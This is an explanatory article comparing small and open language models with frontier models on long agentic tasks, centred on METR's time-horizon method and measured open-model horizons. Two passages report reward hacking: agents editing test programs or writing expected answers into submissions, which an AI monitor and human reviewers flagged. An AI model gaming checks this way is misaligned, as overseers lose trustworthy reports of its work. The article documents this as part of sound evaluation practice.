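# Whether small and open language models match frontier models on long agentic tasks

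## What counts as a small model and what counts as a long task

A language model is a program that continues text piece by piece. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. In late 2026 most frontier models are closed, meaning that the companies that build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep them on their own servers and charge customers for each use. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download, and many also build smaller models that cost less to train or run. On tests made of short questions, small and downloadable models often score close to frontier models. It is less clear whether they do as well on software and research work that takes a person hours or days.

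Suppose two models get the same score on a short science test, and each is then given a programming job that would take an engineer a day. One finishes the job and the other submits a program that does not run, a difference that could not be predicted from their test scores.

A real pair of models from October 2026 comes close to the imagined one. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model from Anthropic. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a release summary on the PyTorch Korea forum, reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. On ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild an entire program, the scores were 31.5% and 65.0%. Unlike the imagined pair, these models also differ on short questions. On HLE-Diamond, a set of expert-level questions, K3.1 Pro scored 39.4%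 and Opus 5.5 scored 65.8%, both without tools. For this pair, HLE-Diamond would have been a better guide to the ProgramBench results than Terminal-Bench was.

### Parameters, compute and open weights

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the parameters sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few experts for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. In Kimi K3, the July 2026 model on which K3.1 Pro builds, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, as Kimi, Moonshot's product brand, explained at the launch. K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for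 each token, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*.

Training compute is the total computation that goes into making a model. Developers usually spend it in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens the behaviour that led to success. A common approximation for the pretraining stage is

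C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six consists of about two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Inference compute is the computation that a finished model uses when it works on a task. Only the first two operations apply there, so it comes to about 2 × N × T for a task in which the model processes T tokens. Both formulas leave out the extra work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

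A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters as files that anyone can download and run, though running them may take a data centre. Wallstreetcn calculates that K3's weights fill about 5.56 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Just holding them takes about seventy graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

### Three senses of "small"

People call a model "small" or "efficient" when it has few parameters, took little compute to train, or costs little to run. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

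A model's total number of parameters determines which hardware can hold it. Inkling 2 Mini has 26.4 billion parameters, occupies about 20 gigabytes and runs offline on a laptop, according to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026). Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Cohere's North Mini Code also has 30 billion, but it uses only 3 billion per token and so does about a tenth of the calculation of Muse Glimmer, which is dense and uses all its parameters for every token. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* therefore compares Muse Glimmer with the dense Qwen3.6 27B rather than with Qwen3.6 30B-A3B, which has 3 billion active parameters. The active count can also understate the calculation. Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion parameters per token but runs its middle layers three times, so it does as much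 calculation as a model with 5.4 billion active parameters.

Product names are a poor guide to model size. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters (*Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026), more than twenty times as many as Inkling 2 Mini. Alibaba uses the name Qwen3.8 for both a model with 27 billion parameters and one with 2.4 trillion.

Several models of intermediate size also matter for the evidence on long tasks. Laguna S 2.1, a coding model from the American company Poolside, has 118 billion parameters and activates 8 billion, according to The Decoder. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has similar proportions, and Moonshot's larger Kimi K2, which had already passed one trillion parameters in 2025. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, released two weeks after Inkling, performs comparably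 to it at about a quarter of the size, according to *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2,780 | 104 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 1,040 | 32.6 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 975 | 41 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 594 | 17 |
| Inkling-Small | Thinking Machines | 276 | 12 |
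| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 124.5 | 12 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | 118 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 116.8 | 5.1 |
| Laguna XS.2 | Poolside | 33.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 | 30 |
| North Mini Code | Cohere | 30 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 | 27 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines | 26.4 | 3.4 (5.4 with repeated layers) |

Training compute is harder to establish, because many developers do not publish the figures needed to calculate it. It can be roughly estimated for two open models. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) gives 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. For Laguna XS.2, the catalogue site labindex gives 3.0 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion tokens, which comes to at least 5.4 × 10²³ operations,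 or roughly a twentieth of Inkling's total. Neither estimate includes reinforcement learning. The same calculation is impossible for K3, the largest open model, because Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used. K3's size shows only that each training token took about two and a half times as much compute as one of Inkling's.

Training compute can also rise without a change in parameter count. K3.1 Pro has the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3, and Moonshot did not repeat the pretraining. It put far more compute into the later stage of training, and the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, rose from about 44 to about 55, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). Training compute is also hard to count when a model is distilled, meaning trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Meta distilled Muse Glimmer from its larger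 model Muse, so counting only the compute that went into Muse Glimmer would understate the computation behind its abilities.

Running cost depends on a model's active parameters, the number of tokens it uses to finish a task and the provider's price. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8 27B are nearly the same total size and both score 20 on the Intelligence Index. Yet Artificial Analysis reports in *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) that an average task costs $0.59 with Inkling 2 Mini and $3.53 with Qwen3.8 27B. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28 and costs $0.15 per task, so the cheapest adequate model may well be a closed one.

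Openness is independent of all three. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model is large and, for an open model, expensive. Huxiu puts the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens at $12, sixteen times the off-peak price of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Conversely, Thinking Machines launched Inkling 2 Small with closed weights, which it planned to publish a week later, after outside safety tests. A result for K3 is therefore evidence about what open developers with large resources can do, but only weak evidence about models that fit on a laptop.

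### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The model itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, a program that supplies the tools, stores the record of the work and runs the model in a loop. In a programming task, the scaffold typically gives the model its instructions, and the model writes a command. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model indicates that it has finished or reaches a limit, and then automatic tests check the result. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes such a procedure at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents. METR staff choose a scaffold for each model on a small set of practice tasks and then run every test task six times.

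The token budget is the most text that a model may read and write in one attempt, and long tasks can use a lot of it. *OWE-Bench* (Hu and Wei, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks, including designing an aircraft. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 54.6%, and used an average of 211 million tokens per task. Hu and Wei also ran six models under different time limits. All six scored higher with more time, and the leader changed from GPT-6 Astra at the shorter limits to Claude Fable 5.2 at the longest.

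*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. A score on a long task therefore depends on the scaffold and budget as well as the model, and a comparison between an open and a closed model is reliable only to the extent that their scaffolds and budgets match.

### What makes a task long

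A long-horizon task is a single piece of work with many dependent steps that would take a skilled person hours or more. The dependence between steps matters as much as the total time. METR illustrates this with a thousand math problems that take an hour each. Solving them all is a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people or copies of a model could work on them in parallel. METR's typical example of a task of several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

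Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, distinguish how much work a task involves from how deeply its steps depend on one another. Renaming a hundred unrelated items in a codebase is a lot of work with almost no depth. Another task might have only four stages: changing how a database organises its records, then the storage code, then the interface, and finally the programs that use it. But each stage depends on the one before, so a mistake in the first can spoil all the others.

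SWE-Milestone, a programming benchmark that Peng and colleagues discuss, shows how much the dependence matters. In one mode, the agent attempts each milestone of a software project from a clean, correct starting point. In the other, it works through the milestones in sequence, building on its own earlier changes. On the project scikit-learn, one agent scored 93.2% in the first mode and 21.1% in the second. These scores alone don't identify the cause of the drop, since a sequence offers more chances to fail even if no single milestone becomes harder.

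A test that stops early can miss a drop in success on longer tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, an open model now several generations old, solved a tool-use task every time when it took two or four steps, but in only about one trial in eight when it took sixteen. All nine models in the study, large and small, fell to a small fraction of their starting scores.

An agent's running time is a poor measure of a task's length. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than the 68 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but its steps were so slow that its median solution took 121 minutes. Step counts are no better, because they also vary between models, and MiniMax M3 needed 218 for the tasks it solved. Human working time avoids both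 problems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in an expert's working time, that a model has an even chance of completing.

Chen and colleagues distinguish a task's length, or horizon, from a model's context length, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Kimi K3 and Inkling 2 Mini both accept a million tokens, although one has a hundred times as many parameters as the other. A scaffold can also help a model with a short context work on a long project by summarising the work so far, though the summaries may leave out a detail that matters later.

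### Three positions

The first position is that open models match frontier models on both long and short tasks. Moonshot comes close to claiming this in its announcement of K3.1 Pro, where the company writes that the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models" across coding, agentic and knowledge tests. The Terminal-Bench result supports this claim, but the ProgramBench result counts against it. Makers of smaller models tend to claim less. Poolside calls Laguna S 2.1 "not yet at the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model*.

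On the second view, small and open models reach each level of performance a fixed number of months after frontier models do, whether the tasks are short or long. Results from Li and colleagues partly support this view. The open models they tested broadly improved with release date, and those from July and August 2026 surpassed those from April and June. But these results don't show whether the lag behind the frontier stays constant.

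The third position is that a gap in sustained work persists and only more compute closes it. The same benchmark is consistent with this, since GPT-6 Astra earned at least 95% of the available credit on 48.1% of the tasks and Kimi K3 did so on 22.1%. But K3 is also the older model, so this one comparison fits a steady lag equally well. Telling the two positions apart requires knowing whether the lag in months is longer on long tasks than on short ones, and whether better data, distillation or scaffolds can shrink it without more training compute.

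If developers with limited compute trail the frontier by a steady number of months, they would catch up that many months after frontier models stopped improving. If only more compute can close the gap, they would stay behind on long tasks for as long as their compute was limited, however well their models did on short tests.

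## How to measure a model's time horizon

Comparing how far small and open models trail frontier models on short and long tasks requires one scale for both. METR's time horizon uses the time humans take to complete a task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues, introduced the method in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the set of tasks in January 2026, and METR published a further update in November.

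### Choosing tasks and timing people

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks from three collections. The 66 shortest, called Software Atomic Actions, take a person between one and thirty seconds. In one, the model must pick out the shell script from a list of four files. These tasks are included because models from before 2023 could do little else. GPT-2, from 2019, has a measured horizon of two seconds. HCAST supplies 97 software tasks that take a person between one minute and thirty hours. In a nine-minute task, the agent must fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it must work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, then write a script that does so. RE-Bench supplies seven machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. A program scores every task.

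METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they could. They had about five years of experience on average and generally got the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half, so one slow worker has less influence on it. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The researchers had no human times for 21 HCAST tasks, so they estimated them.

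For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, dropped 15 tasks and changed the description or the human time of 53 others, which brought the total to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring programs, and others were easy to cheat on. The revision changed some horizons substantially. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

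Horizons from different versions of the suite are therefore not comparable. Mixing them is a particular risk with open models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older figures, and one reason for leaving a model out was that it was far from the frontier when released. Comparing an open model's horizon from the old suite with a closed model's from the new one could make the gap between them look 50% larger, judging by the change in GPT-5's figure.

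### Running the model

METR uses practice tasks to pick a scaffold for each model. The scaffold may be a general-purpose one such as ReAct or a developer's own product such as Claude Code or Codex. For open models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of the tasks, most of which are private. A badly configured host could lower an open model's score for reasons unrelated to its weights.

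The agent attempts each task within a limit on tokens and time. Kwa and colleagues ran each task eight times, and METR now runs each one six times. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the threshold for success at human level. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Some runs pass by reward hacking, meaning the agent gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the test. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, several people review them, and METR corrects the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, because too small a budget would understate the ability of a model that needs many tokens to finish.

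The evaluation software has some effect on the measured horizon. In January 2026 METR switched from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the old tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Both changes were well within the margin of error, but the drop in o3's task scores was statistically significant, so at least part of it was probably real. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was almost the same in both systems.

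### Fitting the curve

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(b). Using the logarithm means assuming that going from ten minutes to twenty adds as much difficulty as going from five hours to ten.

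The 80% horizon is the length at which P equals 0.8, where the odds are four to one. At that point b × (log₂ h50 − log₂ h80) must equal ln 4, so

b = ln 4 / log₂(h50 / h80).

Two published horizons are thus enough to rebuild a model's whole curve.

Kwa and colleagues group similar tasks into families and weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task, instead of sixteen times.

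The last step is a bootstrap, which estimates how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks and runs used. A program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to each sample. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons forms the confidence interval.

These intervals are wide, but much of the error is common to all models. Tasks that take humans the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a sample with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the trend more than any single model's horizon. For the same reason, the intervals of an open and a closed model can overlap widely even if the closed model has the longer horizon in almost every sample.

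### A worked example from 2025

METR's 2025 figures for two models, both now well out of date, show how to use the curve. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that o3 had a 50% horizon of 92 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, had corresponding horizons of 31 and 3.8 minutes. The formula gives b ≈ 0.63 for o3 and b ≈ 0.46 for R1-0528, and the predicted success rates follow from these values.

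| Task length | o3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 83.9% | 61.8% | 22.1 |
| 1 hour | 59.6% | 39.3% | 20.3 |
| 4 hours | 29.5% | 20.6% | 8.9 |
| 16 hours | 10.6% | 9.4% | 1.2 |

The gap in percentage points between two models at a single task length is a poor measure of how far apart they are, because it shrinks when both models fail most tasks or pass nearly all of them. These two models would have very different scores on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks but nearly the same score on 16-hour tasks, because both would fail most of them, not because R1-0528 had caught up on long work.

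Comparing horizons avoids this problem, but the result depends on the success rate chosen. o3's horizon is about three times as long as R1-0528's at a 50% success rate and about five times as long at 80%. R1-0528's curve of success rate against task length is flatter, so its horizon shrinks by a larger factor when a user needs more reliable results.

The two curves also cross at a task length of about 28 hours, beyond which the formula predicts that R1-0528 would do better than o3. This prediction is not credible, because it extends both fitted curves into a region where both models almost always fail and there are hardly any tasks.

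### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The 80% horizon comes from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that such a curve cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at tasks it rarely solves, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model has not become worse at anything.

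Failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. In March, METR (2026) tried other reasonable curves and found that they lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length, and unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The two corrections address different problems, so both could be right, but they leave the 80% horizon much less certain than the 50% one.

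Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the assumption that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles. They used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI without relying on that assumption. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose almost steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method was also better than the usual one at predicting results left out of the fit.

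In the 2025 example, the 80% horizons of R1-0528 and o3 (3.8 and 20 minutes) both lie in the flat stretch, so the fivefold ratio between them probably exaggerates the difference in ability. The 50% horizons (31 and 92 minutes) lie just above the flat stretch, and their threefold ratio is the better guide.

### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR. Success also varies a good deal among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do every two-hour task half of the time.

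A task's length is the time it takes someone new to the work. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real software fixes from METR's own projects, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A task that an experienced employee finishes in twenty minutes may therefore count as a task of several hours. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

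A model with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do a full day of someone's job. Most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score, and the task suite mainly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons in other fields grew exponentially in a similar way, but their lengths were very different.

Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most real work. Their instructions are complete, and an automatic test checks whether the agent has succeeded. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, which lowered their horizons, but they improved at about the same rate on both. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when scored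 on their work as a whole rather than only on what an automatic test can check.

None of this shows whether messy tasks hurt open models' performance more than closed models'. If they do, comparing the models on tidy tasks makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are in practice.

### Long tasks and uncertain human times

A horizon estimate depends mostly on tasks near that length, where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. In 2025 the best models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Their topics were public, so a developer could have trained a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. As a partial check, METR's March note reports the effect of removing the tasks that are themselves public, about 15% of the total. Most models' 50% horizons were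 roughly unchanged. The exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40% because it had done very well on the removed RE-Bench tasks. METR considered those high scores legitimate.

Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The other times are estimates, and some are doubtful. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

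Better figures would take a lot of human work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original paper combined.

The extra tasks narrowed the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate, with a revised estimate of 320 minutes and an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. But the new suite soon became too easy as well. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she did not take the specific number literally. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would drop to one half. In May, METR warned that measurements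 above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

This ceiling can only make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is, because a saturated suite has no harder tasks on which the leading model could show its advantage. If a closed frontier model's true horizon were 40 hours and an open model's were 5, METR could measure the open model fairly well and show that the closed one was ahead, but the size of the lead would be largely guesswork.

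METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%, which makes sense because a person who fails at a task would often have needed longer than those who succeeded. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

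The doubling time doesn't change because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor. The ratio between two models' horizons therefore stays the same. If all of METR's 2025 times were 2.3 times too short, o3's horizon would be about 3.5 hours and R1-0528's about 71 minutes, but o3's would still be three times as long. This stable ratio is the reanalysis's most useful result for judging how far open models trail.

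Errors that differ between short and long tasks do not cancel in this way. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, the newest models would have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true growth would be faster. Kwa and colleagues found another uneven error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes with estimated human times. The estimates fell furthest below contractors' actual times on the easiest tasks. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from the same period, and the underestimates may explain part of that difference.

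The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. The original paper estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the revised one. For models released since 2024, it is 89 days on the revised suite.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about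 110 days, which falls between the two figures from the revised suite of January, so the new tasks give no sign that growth on checkable work has slowed.

The new tasks make it possible to measure longer time horizons, but the time humans need to complete them is still uncertain. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. A horizon of a working week is therefore a rougher figure than the 92 minutes METR once gave for o3.

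Models did less well on tasks that needed judgment. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few of these judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

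OpenAI reported a similar difference in the same week. Its models did worse on work that its employees gave them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of the difference from internal OpenAI and Google data. It puts the 80% time horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons it extrapolates from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long.

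Those multiples are probably too high. Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on a composite index of benchmarks. He also compared 80% horizons, which are the less certain kind. Real assignments can also include some that no one could complete as given, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If one assignment in five were impossible, no model could stay above 80% success at any length. Even if the true multiple were a third as large, a horizon measured on tidy tasks would still greatly overstate the length of everyday work a model can reliably finish. The data cover only the two companies' use of AI on their own work, so they don't show whether the horizon of an open-weight model would shrink more or less than that of a closed one between test tasks and real assignments.

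## What the measured horizons of open and small models show

METR has published horizons for eight open models released since 2024. Each was shorter than the horizon of the best closed model of the same month. All these figures come from METR's original suite, Time Horizon 1.0. The re-estimated horizons METR published with its revised suite in January 2026 include no open models.

| Open model | Released | Parameters in billions, total (active) | Horizon in minutes, suite 1.0 (95% interval) | Best closed model by the end of that month | Its horizon in minutes, suite 1.0 (95% interval) | Ratio |
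|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 72 (72) | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 (9–35) | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 72 (72) | 5.2 (2.2–11) | o1-preview | 22 (11–40) | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 (37) | 18 (9–35) | o1 | 39 (18–82) | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 (37) | 27 (14–51) | o1 | 39 (18–82) | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 2025 | 671 (37) | 23 (11–42) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 (28–89) | 2.3 |
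| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 671 (37) | 31 (13–64) | o3 | 92 (46–169) | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 (5.1) | 45 (roughly 23–90) | GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1,040 (32.6) | 58 (roughly 29–116) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 5.0 |

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company. Its R1 models are versions of V3 that it trained to reason at length before answering, and the four-digit endings in the model names are update dates. The rough intervals for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking run from half the estimate to double it, because METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes its intervals as often a factor of two wide in both directions.

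### Whether the gap grew

The ratios are weaker evidence than they appear to be, both that open models were catching up until January 2025 and that they fell behind again afterward.

Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. The early ratios compare horizons in this range, where a small gain in ability lengthens a model's horizon a lot, so the eightfold lead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over Qwen2-72B probably overstates the gap in ability between them. DeepSeek's progress from 18 to 31 minutes between December 2024 and May 2025 probably overstates its improvement too, since its models' average score on the tasks rose only from 47% to 54%.

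The ratios for late 2025 depend on which day of the month is used. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025, the best closed model was still GPT-5, whose horizon was 2.4 times as long. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR put at 162 minutes at the time and at 173 in its January list, three times K2 Thinking's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5, also from November, brings the ratio to five, but the interval for its horizon runs from under two hours to 21 hours. When each open model is compared with the best closed model available on its release day, the ratio stays between about 1.5 and 3 from DeepSeek-V3 onwards, with no clear trend. The data therefore support a closed-model lead of roughly two to three times in 2025, but do not show whether that lead was growing.

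Even that conclusion is open to question, because the intervals for DeepSeek-R1 and o1 almost coincide, and those for R1-0528 and o3 overlap. But much of the error is common to all models, and the closed model is ahead in all eight rows. Part of this lead arises because each row uses the best of several closed models that METR measured, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. According to *tdko's Shortform*, METR gave one closed flagship, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a horizon of only 39 minutes, less than it later gave the open model gpt-oss-120b.

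*How to game the METR plot* warns against using METR's 14 tasks of one to four hours to compare closed and open progress. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours and none of those of two to four hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The criticism applies mainly to the closed models, because their 2025 horizons mostly fell in this range, where there are few tasks. The open models' horizons were all under an hour, where METR has many more tasks. The open models' figures are therefore more reliable, and most of the uncertainty in the ratios comes from the closed models' figures.

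o3's lead over R1-0528 was larger at 80% reliability than at 50%, but later models do not repeat the pattern consistently. METR's 80% horizons are 7 minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 27 for GPT-5, a ratio of nearly four. For K2 Thinking and Opus 4.5 they are 12 and 27 minutes, a ratio of little more than two, where the 50% horizons differ fivefold.

These swings are probably mostly noise. METR fits a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a single slope, the ratio between two models' horizons is the same at 80% success as at 50%.

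### How METR tested the DeepSeek and Qwen models

Six of the eight open-model figures come from one study, *Details about METR's preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models*, which METR published in June 2025. Each model attempted 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench eight times, and METR added the very short Software Atomic Actions tasks before fitting the curves. The models worked in Triframe, one of METR's own scaffolds, which METR adjusted slightly for each model. METR accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to the companies hosting them.

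METR used an AI monitor built on o4-mini to check the transcripts for cheating and set the scores of flagged runs to zero. People then read the runs the monitor rated most suspicious and found 38 real cheating attempts among nearly 6,300 runs, 15 of them by R1-0528. Typically the agent wrote the expected answers into its submission or edited the test program, which the instructions forbade. None of these attempts earned full marks, so cheating had little effect on the horizons.

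METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 were about as capable as frontier models of late 2024. R1-0528's time horizon of 31 minutes is consistent with this, since it falls between 29 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 minutes for o1, from December 2024.

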